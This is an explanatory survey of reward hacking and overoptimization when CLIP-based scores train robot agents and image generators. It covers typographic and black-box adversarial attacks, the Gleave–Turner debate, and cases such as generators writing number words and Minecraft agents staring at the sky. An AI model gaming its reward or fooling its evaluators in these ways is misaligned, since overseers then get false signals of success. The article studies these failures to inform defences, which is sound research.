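Averages become a less reliable guide as $\beta$ falls. Suppose one failure in a thousand scores 0.95 by accident, perhaps because of an odd pose. The average reward for failures rises only from 0.2 to 0.20075, so the rule for weak optimization still predicts that failures will decline. But at $\beta=0.02$, those high-scoring failures would make up about 46% of all attempts. Luo and colleagues point out that under strong optimization, an outcome's share of attempts depends on how much of the top of the score distribution it occupies.

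### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a policy keeps gaining reward while its real performance falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in language models in 2022, and Luo and colleagues cite later work that found it in image generators. They also cite studies from 2025 in which a reward model's accuracy on fixed test data only imperfectly predicted the results of training a policy with that model.

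Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, observed overoptimization with DDPO, a method that trains an image generator by reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they rewarded the generator with one learned score and checked the images with another. For one of four prompts, the second score began to fall within 25,000 reward evaluations, though they did not consider the decline severe.

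Black and colleagues know of no general way to prevent overoptimization. They cite a suggestion by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty may in practice do no more than early stopping. Black and colleagues used no penalty, and for their sample images they chose by hand the last checkpoint before quality began to deteriorate. If the suggestion is right, moving down the table above is roughly like training for longer, and the formula is a rough guide even to runs without a penalty.

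The humanoid of Rocamonde and colleagues fits this account less closely. They trained it with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that has no penalty for leaving a starting policy but adds a bonus for acting unpredictably. This bonus works like a KL penalty measured from completely random movement, so the relevant starting shares are those of random movement, which almost never contains a proper kneel or a stable pose that resembles one.

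### What the agent never tries

The formula multiplies each share by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a share of zero stays zero however high the reward. A very small share is almost as safe in practice, because training can only learn from attempts that happen. If a fake occurs once in a million attempts and outscores success by 0.1, then under the formula it becomes as common as the successes in the example at a $\beta$ of about 0.008. But a run of 50,000 attempts would have about a 5% chance of including even one such fake, unless the policy changed during the run in a way that made such fakes more common.

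Policies can acquire new behaviour during training. Black and colleagues trained one generator on 135 prompts, which combined 45 animals with three activities. For some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the original generator never produced a correct picture. They argue that training on that prompt alone would probably never have helped, since there would have been no reward to learn from. The generator improved on it by learning from the other prompts. A trick could spread in the same way, from a prompt where it occurs by chance to one where it never occurred before training. Luo and colleagues treat the formula as only a first approximation when training adjusts a whole network, because such training also creates new behaviour.

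This limits a check that they propose, which is to run the starting policy before training, label the outcomes, score every attempt with the candidate reward, and look for failures that outscore their competitors. In their studies, the check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It can only detect failures that appear in the sample. If fakes make up 1% of attempts, a sample of 120 will contain none about 30% of the time.

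Training can find a fooling image much more easily if a partly finished version already raises the reward. Suppose an agent writes eight letters at random, and only the exact word "kneeling" raises its reward. There are $26^8$ possible strings, about 209 billion, so the agent would almost certainly never find the word. If every correct letter raised the reward a little, the agent could change one letter at a time and keep the improvements, which would take at most 208 tries.

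Real CLIP rewards lie somewhere between these extremes, but there is little evidence on where. Liu and colleagues found that the attention heads that respond to writing also respond to scrambled letter shapes, but that does not show that a half-formed "kneeling" raises the score for kneeling in particular. The best sign that half-formed words can raise a reward comes from DDPO, whose generator learned to write garbled number words when trained on a different vision-language reward.

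An agent in a furnished room may not have to form the letters itself. If it moves its camera toward a label that names the goal, the score may rise with every step, which would give the agent a gradual path to a typographic attack.

A threshold, like the one in Baumli and colleagues' reward, removes this partial credit for half-finished kneels as well as for half-formed words. It can therefore delay learning the task as much as it delays discovering a trick.

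### Enough scores, too little control

An attack that uses only a model's scores gives an idea of how many evaluations such a search needs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) fooled image classifiers without access to gradients or weights. The method first adds thin vertical stripes that shift every pixel value up or down by the maximum allowed amount. It then picks a randomly placed square and shifts each colour channel inside it up or down at random. It keeps the change only if the correct class's score falls relative to that of its closest rival. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule as the search continues.

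The untargeted attack, limited to 10,000 queries per image, failed on 0.0% of images for two of three ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. Targeted attacks, the kind that can raise a CLIP reward, usually take more queries, so 10,000 is only a rough low estimate of the number needed.

The table compares this limit with the number of scores that three training methods use.

| Search | Scores used | What it controls |
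|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, one image | up to 10,000 | every pixel value, within the bound |
| Luo and colleagues, one robot policy | 5,040 | the movements of a robot arm |
| Black and colleagues, one image generator | about 50,000 | the picture, through the generator's weights |
| Rocamonde and colleagues, one humanoid policy | 10 million | 17 motorized joints |

The humanoid trains for 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, and CLIP scores the frame at every step, for a total of 10 million scores. That would be enough for ten targeted attacks, even if each needed a hundred times the limit for Square Attack. The image generator gets fewer scores and has to divide them among many prompts. Spread evenly over 135 prompts, 50,000 scores would allow about 370 per prompt, although the generator can apply what it learns from one prompt to another.

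The numbers are large enough that a robot is limited more by what it can change in the image. Square Attack can set any group of pixels directly and keep the result, whereas the humanoid's best small movement has only about 1.2% of the effect of an unrestricted pixel change, by the previous section's estimate.

Ten million scores are also too few to search all the humanoid's poses. Trying every combination of just two values for each of its 23 configuration numbers takes $2^{23}$, or about 8.4 million, evaluations. That many scores are ample if the score rises gradually toward a misleading pose, but the search could easily miss a misleading pose with no rise in score around it.

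An image generator has much more control. When Black and colleagues rewarded their generator for pictures that were hard to compress, it eventually produced high-frequency noise with no recognizable content. This shows that training can move a generator far from natural pictures when the reward favours it, but not that the generator could produce the exact pattern of an adversarial perturbation.

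### Does a reward have to withstand an optimizer?

AI safety researchers disagree about how much these weaknesses matter for training agents. Adam Gleave (2023) argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a learned reward has to withstand the system that trains on it. Many AI safety plans rely on a helper model to train or check the main one. When the helper supplies the reward, any input that fools it also lets the main system do better at its training objective. Gleave thinks this is why reward hacking is so common.

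The main system does not have to be clever for this to happen. Gleave writes that in practice the adversary might be a fairly simple optimization process such as stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights. In a table of subjective ratings, reinforcement learning on a learned reward has a high risk of exploitation. Imitation learning, in which a system copies demonstrations, has a low to medium risk because the system is not rewarded for misleading the helper.

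Gleave's strongest evidence comes from the board game Go. The FAR AI team trained an adversary against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. In some runs, an adversary that started from random weights was winning decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time. The adversaries could make only legal moves, so the weaknesses were within their reach, just as a misleading pose is within a robot's reach.

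However, the adversary had no realistic prospect of beating KataGo by playing better Go, whereas a humanoid with a CLIP reward can get most of the available reward by kneeling, which is the intended task. The Go result shows that training can find an exploit when the intended behavior is unlikely to succeed, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when the intended behavior works and is easier to find than an exploit.

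A frozen CLIP reward cannot be corrected during training, and even reward models that are corrected are not completely protected. Language reward models can still give high scores to gibberish after repeated rounds of correction, and Gleave cites this as the reason their users add a KL penalty.

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, rejects the demand for a reward without exploitable errors. Turner agrees that fooling inputs exist, and is 95% confident that any function meant to grade a superintelligent agent's plans will have them, but disagrees about what training does with them.

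Turner compares reward to a chisel. Each update changes the network according to the scores of things that actually happened, making the behaviour behind a high score more likely in similar situations. A reward does not have to be right about every conceivable input, just as a chisel does not have to look like the statue. Someone training a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though lifted paws are not the goal.

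Turner contrasts two kinds of agent. One has learned to want diamonds and makes decisions with diamonds in mind. The other wants its plans to get high grades from something that estimates how many diamonds they will produce. Only the second has a reason to look for mistakes in the grading, and Turner advises against building it. A planner that searched for the actions with the highest CLIP score would be an agent of the second kind.

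For CLIP rewards, Gleave's argument implies that a fooling image within the agent's reach is always a danger, and that the agent is more likely to find it with longer or stronger training. Turner's argument implies that the danger depends on what the agent does early on. If it happens to kneel first, training will reinforce kneeling, and a card with "kneeling" written on it has no effect unless the agent holds it up. Both arguments imply that near misses, such as a half-bent pose that CLIP scores as a kneel, will cause trouble, because the agent will pass through them while learning to kneel.

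A small calculation supports part of Turner's case. In the simplest policy gradient method, the policy stores one number $\theta_c$ for each outcome and chooses outcomes in proportion to $e^{\theta_c}$. Training changes each number at the rate

$$p_c\,(r_c-\bar r)$$

where $p_c$ is the outcome's current share and $\bar r$ the current average reward. In the worked example, the rate starts at $0.20\times(0.8-0.327)\approx0.095$ for successes and $0.01\times(0.9-0.327)\approx0.006$ for fakes. The successes get about 16 times as much reinforcement, despite their lower reward, because they happen 20 times as often.

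If training continues at these rates, successes pass 80% while fakes peak at about 1.3% and then fall below 1%. Fakes eventually overtake successes, but this takes more than a thousand times as many updates. The KL formula gives the end result of optimization, while this calculation shows that simple training can produce mostly successes for a very long time before getting there. A neural network changes many behaviours with every update, so a real run would not follow either calculation exactly.

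The protection also depends on the training algorithm. Turner's description fits DDPO well because DDPO is a policy gradient method. Soft Actor-Critic trains a second network to predict future reward, then adjusts the policy toward the actions with the highest predicted reward. Those can include actions the agent has not tried, so the search is more directed than one that repeats what worked before.

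*When is reward ever the optimization target* raises the broader objection that even simple policy gradients can, through meta-learning, produce agents that pursue reward. In meta-learning, a network trained on many tasks acquires its own learning procedure, which it can use within a single episode. An agent that trained on thousands of goal prompts and could see its score might learn to experiment until the score went up. This seems less likely for a humanoid that trains on a single prompt and never receives its reward as an input.

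Choosing which policy to keep adds optimization beyond the training itself. Rocamonde and colleagues saved a copy of the humanoid's policy every 128,000 steps, trained each task with four random seeds, and evaluated the copy with the highest CLIP reward. They were therefore choosing the best of about 300 policies by a score that might be wrong. If a few of those policies had learned a high-scoring trick, this choice would favour them.

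A good way to test this disagreement would be to keep training an agent long after it has mastered its task. Gleave's argument suggests that higher-scoring fooling images would eventually displace real successes, while Turner's implies that the agent would keep doing the task unless it happened upon something with a higher reward. Rocamonde and colleagues left the robustness of CLIP rewards under such optimization pressure to future work.

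## What happens when an image generator is trained on such a reward?

An image generator can exploit a faulty reward more directly than a robot can, because the reward model scores the generator's output itself, with no camera, body or room in between. Generators trained on learned rewards have written a number word instead of drawing the right number of animals, and have come to produce gaudy colours and distorted shapes. Signs of adversarial pixel noise come mostly from systems that follow the gradient of a CLIP score while generating a single image.

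The robot's reward $f(\psi(s))$ becomes $f(x)$, where $x$ is the finished picture. Stable Diffusion, the generator in the best-known experiment, works on a compressed code of 16,384 numbers. A frozen decoder expands the code into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, but it can't render every pixel pattern. This limit does not rule out fooling images, since Freiberger and colleagues made master images by searching only the inputs of an image generator's decoder.

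### Denoising as a series of decisions

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. DDPO, the method of Black and colleagues, treats each step as a decision. The state consists of the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current noisy picture $x_t$. The action is the slightly cleaner picture $x_{t-1}$. The network predicts an average $\mu_\theta$ for that next picture, and the sampler adds random noise of a known size $\sigma_t$, so the probability of each action has an exact formula:

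$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)=-\frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}+\text{constant}$$

The picture $x_0$ is finished after 50 steps, and only then does the reward model score it. Training follows the gradient

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

In practice, the algorithm first subtracts the prompt's average reward from each picture's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The update then moves the network's predictions toward the random choices that led to above-average pictures and away from those that led to below-average ones. If a random smudge looks like a letter and raises the score, such smudges become a little more likely.

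Each round of training generates 256 pictures, scores them and makes four updates on batches of 64. A clipping rule discourages large changes to the model within a round. A run of 50,000 pictures, or about 195 rounds, took roughly four hours on a cluster of Google TPU chips.

### Writing the answer into the picture

The experiment in which the generator learned to write did not use a CLIP cosine. Its reward came from the captioning model LLaVA, which answered the question "what is happening in this image?" A measure called BERTScore then compared the answer with the prompt. If $\mathbf c_i$ are vectors for the $n$ words of the prompt and $\mathbf d_j$ are vectors for the words of the answer, the reward is

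$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\cos(\mathbf c_i,\mathbf d_j)$$

A word of the prompt counts as covered if something close to it appears anywhere in the answer. Extra words in the answer lower the score only slightly.

Training made the pictures match their prompts much better when the prompts combined an animal with an activity. For prompts of the form "n animals", the generator wrote text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack on LLaVA. Their examples show that training can lead to such an attack, but they don't report how often it does.

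Black and colleagues don't name LLaVA's image encoder. The LLaVA that Schlarmann and colleagues later attacked used OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, so a CLIP encoder was probably involved here too. The word may have shifted the image embedding toward "six", which is the only way it could raise a plain CLIP cosine reward. But LLaVA may instead have read the word and repeated it in its answer.

Directly optimizing a CLIP cosine can also produce words. *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) describes a program that starts with random coloured curves and follows the gradient of the cosine to adjust their positions, thickness and colours until the drawing matches a prompt. For "Yeti taking a selfie", letters resembling "Yeti" appeared in a corner. For "Third Eye", words resembling "third" and "eye" appeared all over the drawing. Frans and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the behaviour,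 so they don't show how often it happens either. The program also optimizes one drawing at a time rather than training a network, so the examples show that following the gradient of the CLIP score can produce words, but not that a generator in training would learn to write them.

Frans and colleagues could reduce the writing with a negative prompt. If $\mathbf n$ is the embedding of "Words and text", the program maximizes

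$$\cos(\text{CLIP}_I(x),\mathbf g)-0.3\,\cos(\text{CLIP}_I(x),\mathbf n)$$

A drawing for a hashtag prompt repeated the word "hashtag" many times. Adding the negative prompt produced a drawing with fewer words and a set of faces like those on social media. Many other negative prompts had almost no effect.

Unwanted lettering still appears in the output of much newer generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator. Their reward combined a model of human preferences, trained on about 5 million votes, with checklists of what each prompt asked for. When they examined 205 failures of their best first-stage generator, one of two recurring patterns was garbled text that the prompt had not requested, such as strings of letters on a napkin.

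This case only partly resembles the turtles, because the letters on the napkin don't spell the prompt and the preference model was built on Qwen3.6-27B, not CLIP. Before this training, FLUX.2 already tended to produce gibberish on signs and labels unless the prompt supplied the text, according to its official instructions for rewriting prompts. Training may have strengthened that tendency without any word causing the reward model to misidentify what the picture showed.

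### Following the gradient

The best-known suggestion that a generator was producing adversarial noise comes from Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*. They used CLIP to steer a diffusion model while it was making a picture. At each denoising step, they shifted the predicted average in the direction that improves the match with the caption:

$$\hat\mu=\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\big(f(x_t)\cdot g(c)\big)$$

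Here $f$ and $g$ give CLIP's image and text embeddings, $\Sigma$ is the variance of the noise at that step, and $s$ sets the strength of the steering. They compared this with classifier-free guidance, which uses no outside scorer and instead runs the generator with and without the caption and exaggerates the difference.

CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that the guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that measured the score, so they asked people to compare the pictures. The table gives the results as rounded Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

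| Method | Match with caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 111 | 83 |
| CLIP guidance | 29 | −73 |
| No guidance | −106 | −89 |

By the Elo formula, people would choose pictures made with classifier-free guidance as the better match in about 62% of comparisons with CLIP-guided ones. But CLIP-guided pictures would win about 69% of comparisons with unguided ones, so some of the higher CLIP score reflected real improvement. The ratings show that CLIP overstated the gain, but not what in the pictures caused this. It could have been style as well as noise.

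Nichol and colleagues steered the generator with a ViT-L that they had trained on noisy images, and measured the result with a different encoder, OpenAI's public ViT-B/16. Whatever inflated the score therefore carried over from one encoder to the other.

CLIPDraw shows more plainly that noise can earn a high score. The program normally makes several copies of the drawing, crops and tilts each one at random, and adds up their scores. When Frans and colleagues switched this off, the drawings scored high but looked like nonsense to people. Tilting the picture disables patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but written words can still raise the score. The words in "Third Eye" appeared with the cropping and tilting switched on.

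Methods such as DRaFT, ReFL and AlignProp train a generator by backpropagating the reward's gradient through the denoising steps into the network's weights. For every picture, the gradient gives how the score would respond to a change in each pixel value, whereas DDPO uses only the score from the reward model.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the sampler adds independent noise to $d$ numbers and the score responds to them linearly. The algorithm averages the noise in $N$ samples, weighting each by how far its score lies above or below the mean. The cosine between this average and the true gradient is then about

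$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d}}$$

For one denoising step in Stable Diffusion, $d$ is 16,384, and 256 samples give a cosine of 0.12. If the pictures differ mainly along ten directions, such as brighter colours or more lettering, the same number of samples gives 0.98. Training by sampling and scoring should therefore find broad, visible changes long before finely tuned noise. DDPO's exploits fit this prediction, except in the run that rewarded pictures for being hard to compress, where adding noise directly raised the reward.

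Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, agree that reinforcement learning overoptimizes less than gradient methods do but needs more samples. Their comparison suggests that this is partly because it learns more slowly. When they raised DDPO's updates from 2 to 100 per round, the generator learned faster, but its pictures scored lower on reward models it had not trained on. At equal scores from an aesthetic reward, pictures from DDPO and AlignProp had both settled into much the same style, backgrounds and sunlight.

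A method that uses the reward's gradient can still score lower than one that doesn't. Black and colleagues compared DDPO, which doesn't use this gradient, with a method that follows the aesthetic reward's gradient during sampling without changing the generator's weights. For the prompt "wolf", the gradient method raised the average score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63 using the scores of 20,000 pictures.

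### Do exploited images sit on narrow peaks?

If a high score depends on finely tuned pixels, a small change to the picture should destroy much of it. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, turn this idea into a measurement. They define the sharpness of a reward $r$ as the average drop from a picture's score to the lowest score nearby:

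$$S=\mathbb E\Big[r(x)-\min_{\|\epsilon\|<\rho}r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on HPSv2, a reward model that other researchers had made by fine-tuning CLIP on people's choices between pictures. During training, they tracked the sharpness and the scores from two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, which they used as proxies for human preference. Both scores tended to fall as sharpness rose, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward.

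These correlations are weak evidence about peaks, because any two quantities that change steadily during a training run will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. PickScore and HPSv2 are also both fine-tuned CLIP models, so they may share some faults.

Kim and Sim also changed the training, which is a better test. They replaced each picture's score with an estimate of the lowest score among slightly altered versions of it, and did the same for small changes to the generator's weights. On one benchmark, AlignProp alone raised HPSv2 from 23.57 to 24.93 while PickScore fell from 20.55 to 20.21, a mild case of reward hacking. With this flattened reward, HPSv2 rose to 32.02 and PickScore to 21.53. In a study of larger generators, 17 people favoured the flattened version in 57% to 68% of comparisons. Kim and Sim treat this only as supporting evidence because the group was so small.

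The method seems to help, but the results fit the narrow-peak explanation poorly. If flattening worked by keeping the generator away from false peaks, it should have lowered the HPSv2 score. The score was higher in every reported comparison for three generators, so flattening may mainly improve training.

The neighbourhood is also tiny. Kim and Sim found that $\rho=0.01$ worked best. As the formula is written, $\rho$ is the length of the change to the whole picture. Spread over a 512 by 512 picture with pixel values from 0 to 1, it changes each value by about 0.003 of a brightness step on the 0 to 255 scale. At that scale, sharpness measures how steep the score is but gives little information about how wide the peak is. A picture with a word across the sky, or with a lurid orange sky, would keep its score under such a change, so flattening offers no obvious protection against either.

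### Gaudy colours and broken shapes

Style is harder to classify as an exploit than a misspelled number is. The aesthetic reward in DDPO is a linear function of the CLIP image embedding,

$$r(x)=\mathbf w\cdot\text{CLIP}_I(x)+b$$

which has the form of the plain cosine reward with $\mathbf w$ in place of the goal prompt's embedding. LAION fitted it to 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated pictures were mostly artwork. Trained on this reward, the generator stopped producing natural-looking animals and produced paintings and drawings of them. Whether that is reward hacking depends on what the designer wanted, since the raters really did like artwork.

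The generator trained with a reward based on LLaVA's captions also began to make more cartoon-like pictures, though the reward didn't directly favor that style. Black and colleagues suggest that web pictures of animals doing chores are probably cartoons more often than photographs, or that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily. The style would exploit the reward only if the second explanation is right.

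Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator with 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions, for about 3,000 steps. One run used HPS, the CLIP-based preference reward. Others used an object detector, HPS and the detector together, or a language model that checks whether a picture matches its prompt.

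When the small generator was trained on HPS, its HPS and aesthetic scores rose while measures of whether it had drawn the right objects fell. Its pictures became vivid and oversaturated. Its scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, and Hong and colleagues plot the run only up to that point. The first 1,200 steps are better evidence of reward hacking than the collapse is. Reward hacking requires a high reward, so if the HPS score collapsed with the others, the end of the run was a breakdown of training instead.

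Every run also produced broken shapes, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards score such images lower, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each pair made for the same prompt, with one picture clean and the other showing visible artifacts. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is no better than chance. The aesthetic reward did so in 42%. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean picture 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290.

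Hong and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their description of the artifacts as a loophole that the generator exploits. A reward that doesn't distinguish clean pictures from broken ones doesn't penalize artifacts, but on average it doesn't favour them either. The artifacts may be side effects of optimizing for vivid colours, or of changing the network so much. They appeared under all four rewards, which fits this explanation at least as well as the loophole one.

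Their remedy is a second reward, ArtifactReward. They ask Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and compute

$$\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

from the probabilities of the two answers. An automatic procedure rewrote the question many times and kept the wordings that best separated clean from faulty pictures. This needed only about 200 labelled examples. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of the pairs.

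The table shows the results of adding it to HPS. GPT-4o judged the pictures on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require general knowledge, such as what people eat at the Mid-Autumn Festival. Consistency measures whether the picture shows what the prompt implies.

| Generator and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
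| Trained on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| Trained on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| Trained on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

"Untrained" here means before reinforcement learning. In the large generator, HPS training improved aesthetic quality but worsened the other two measures, as expected from reward hacking. In the small generator, all three improved, perhaps because it had more room to improve. ArtifactReward raised realism in both generators but reversed part of the aesthetic gain.

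Ban and colleagues ran a baseline closer to a plain CLIP reward. They trained FLUX.2-dev with a published recipe that rewards CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore together, and adds a check on objects or lettering in two of its five stages. Even at its best checkpoint, the trained generator won only 29% of comparisons with the original when judged by Gemini, and 40% when judged by GPT-5.4. The test used a single random seed and doesn't isolate CLIPScore, which is the plain cosine. Still, optimizing three scores built on CLIP made a strong generator worse in this run.

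### Remedies inside the training loop

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training algorithm. They gave the generator a reward at every denoising step, estimated by a small extra network called a critic, and found that the critic overfitted to its early experience. When they trained the generator on the aesthetic reward, periodically resetting the critic's active neurons improved the generator's ImageReward score more than a KL penalty did. To their surprise, resetting the inactive neurons made overoptimization worse. ImageReward is also a learned reward, though, so this test would miss an exploit that raises both scores.

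Adding a detector to the reward, as Hong and colleagues did, creates a new score for the generator to chase. Ban and colleagues therefore use their detectors as a veto. Let $z$ be a picture's preference score, shifted so that the average is zero, and let $v$ be 1 if a detector finds a known exploit and 0 otherwise. The score becomes

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

Suppose a picture with garbled text on a napkin has a preference score of 1.2 and a clean one has 0.8. The veto cuts the first score to 0, so the clean picture scores higher. A picture that scores −0.5 keeps that score whether or not it contains garbled text. The veto never adds reward, so the generator can't gain any merely by passing the detector's check.

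With Gemini as the judge, the generator trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2-dev. It won 52.6% when Ban and colleagues instead added the detectors' outputs to the reward. The gap was similar when PickScore supplied the preference score. This shows that adding a detector's output to the reward can backfire. It doesn't contradict the gains from ArtifactReward, which gives a graded score for a broad fault, whereas these detectors make narrow checks.

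The veto raised the share of wins due to clean lettering from 3% to 9%, but it did not raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without any detectors. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the veto gave the highest win rate, 66.0%. On Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between pairs of pictures, the averaged generator rated 69 points above the original. A generator can evidently learn exploits and still improve in most people's judgment.

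The veto works only against exploits already found. Ban and colleagues trained a generator, examined its failures, wrote a detector for each pattern and trained again. Their text detector checks whether a picture contains garbled, misspelled or meaningless text. It would probably have caught "sixx ttutttas", but a picture of eight turtles neatly labeled "six turtles" would pass. For prompts that leave no room for additions, a separate checklist covers prominent details nobody requested and might catch the label. Fewer than a third of the training prompts were of that kind.

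## Have agents trained on a CLIP reward exploited it?

Some agents have exploited CLIP-style rewards in simple ways. Agents in Minecraft learned to stare at an animal instead of hunting it, or to look at the sky. A robot arm moved to where it would have been after opening a door, without touching the handle. None of the studies describing these agents reports one that learned to show the camera a written word, an adversarial patch or pixel noise. Many other failures are hard to classify because researchers usually report how often an agent succeeded, not how much reward it earned when it failed.

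### Eight poses for a humanoid

Rocamonde and colleagues gave their simulated humanoid eight tasks, each with a one-sentence goal prompt, and used the plain cosine similarity as the reward. One author watched 100 episodes per task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the right pose for at least 50 of the episode's 100 steps.

| Task | Success rate | Suggested reason for failure |
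|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, side splits | 100% each | |
| Hands on hips | 64% | CLIP can't tell the pose from ordinary standing |
| Arms crossed | 0% | The same |
| Standing on one leg | 0% | Very hard or impossible, because the model's feet are round |

The five perfect scores are the best evidence against the concern that agents exploit a CLIP reward. Each task had four training runs of 10 million scored frames each, and the rater watched the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. Choosing the policy this way would have favoured any behaviour that exploited the reward and scored higher than the real pose.

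The three failures are harder to interpret. If CLIP can't distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing, a robot that just stands may earn nearly the full reward while failing the task, which would be a mild form of reward hacking. If the score is low or noisy in both poses, the reward is uninformative. One could check by putting the simulated robot in the correct pose by hand and comparing its score with the trained policy's, but Rocamonde and colleagues don't report doing this. Even that check might not explain the failure to stand on one leg, since a robot that can't balance on one foot would fail under a perfect reward too.

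Goal-baseline regularization made little difference on these tasks at a strength of 0.2 and generally made results worse at higher strengths. If the policies had been gaining reward from details unrelated to the prompts, removing those details should have helped. The lack of improvement is weak evidence against that kind of exploit, but the regularization would not remove the reward for a pose that CLIP mistakes for crossed arms.

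### Kneeling with smaller encoders

The humanoid knelt in 100% of episodes when trained with the ViT-bigG-14 encoder and in none when trained with RN50, ViT-L-14 or ViT-H-14. Each result comes from two training runs.

To compare the encoders without training a policy, Rocamonde and colleagues labelled images by hand as kneeling or not kneeling. They then computed the EPIC distance, a measure of how much two reward functions differ. For a yes-or-no goal like this one, it simplifies to

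$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the human label. A perfect match gives 0, and an unrelated reward gives about 0.71. The distance shrank smoothly as the encoders grew, with no sign of the sudden jump from 0% to 100% success.

With the smaller encoders, the scores for kneeling also overlapped more with those for other poses, which suggests that these encoders' rewards were uninformative. But the labelled images came from a training run with the largest encoder. A policy trained on ViT-H-14 may have settled into a high-scoring wrong pose that doesn't appear in those images.

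The graphics also mattered, and more than the camera position did. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot knelt in only 36% of episodes, and more realistic colours alone raised this to 91%. The robot could adopt the same poses in both versions, so the encoder probably had trouble interpreting the original images. Similarly, agents failed to learn MountainCar with its default cartoon graphics, but with realistic textures they solved it every time for most regularization strengths.

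### An agent with a keyboard

Baumli and colleagues trained agents on many goals and tested them on held-out goals. In Playhouse, the simulated home, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or place it near another object. On the Android phone, it had to open an app. One set of tasks used ten common apps, such as Gmail and Calculator, and another added fifty less familiar ones. Only CLIP supplied the training reward, while the simulator recorded true success for comparison.

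In Baumli and colleagues' experiments, the CLIP reward and the true reward rose together, with a steady gap between them. They did not see reward hacking within their training budget. They define reward hacking strictly, as the true reward dropping while the CLIP reward keeps rising, so an agent can be rewarded for failures without meeting the definition. For example, if CLIP gives the reward in 80 of 100 episodes and the agent reaches the goal in 65, CLIP rewarded at least 15 failures, even if both numbers are still rising. The plots also compare CLIP reward during training with true reward on the held-out goals, so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar goals rather than false positives.

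As encoders grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, they judged recorded Playhouse episodes more accurately, and the agents trained on them earned higher true reward. This is some evidence against exploitation. If the agents had quickly learned to exploit each encoder's worst errors, accuracy on recorded episodes would have been a poor predictor of their true reward.

The phone tasks are especially relevant to typographic attacks, though Baumli and colleagues don't make this inference. A phone screen is full of words, including app names, and the agent could type as well as tap and swipe. Prompts that described the desired screen, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than the instruction "Open [TASK]". An agent could also put the word "Gmail" on the screen by typing it into a search box, without opening the app. If one such frame had passed the threshold, the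 agent would have received the reward and the episode would have ended.

Baumli and colleagues report no such behaviour, but the agent would have gained little from it. Opening an app may take only a tap or two, while typing its name takes several actions. A home screen that shows many app names also raises the scores of the rival prompts, so those names would give the agent little advantage.

### Looking at the sky

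The clearest exploit comes from Minecraft, where the agent controls the camera. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained agents with a graded softmax reward from MineCLIP, the video-scoring model from *MineDojo*, and a separate reward for real success.

When the task was to hunt a chicken, the agent kept looking at the sky and never succeeded. Jiang and colleagues infer that the sky earned a high reward. They blame MineCLIP's training data, in which the narration of YouTube videos often doesn't match what is on screen. The softmax may also have contributed, because it can assign the goal prompt a high probability for a view of empty sky if the other prompts match that view even less.

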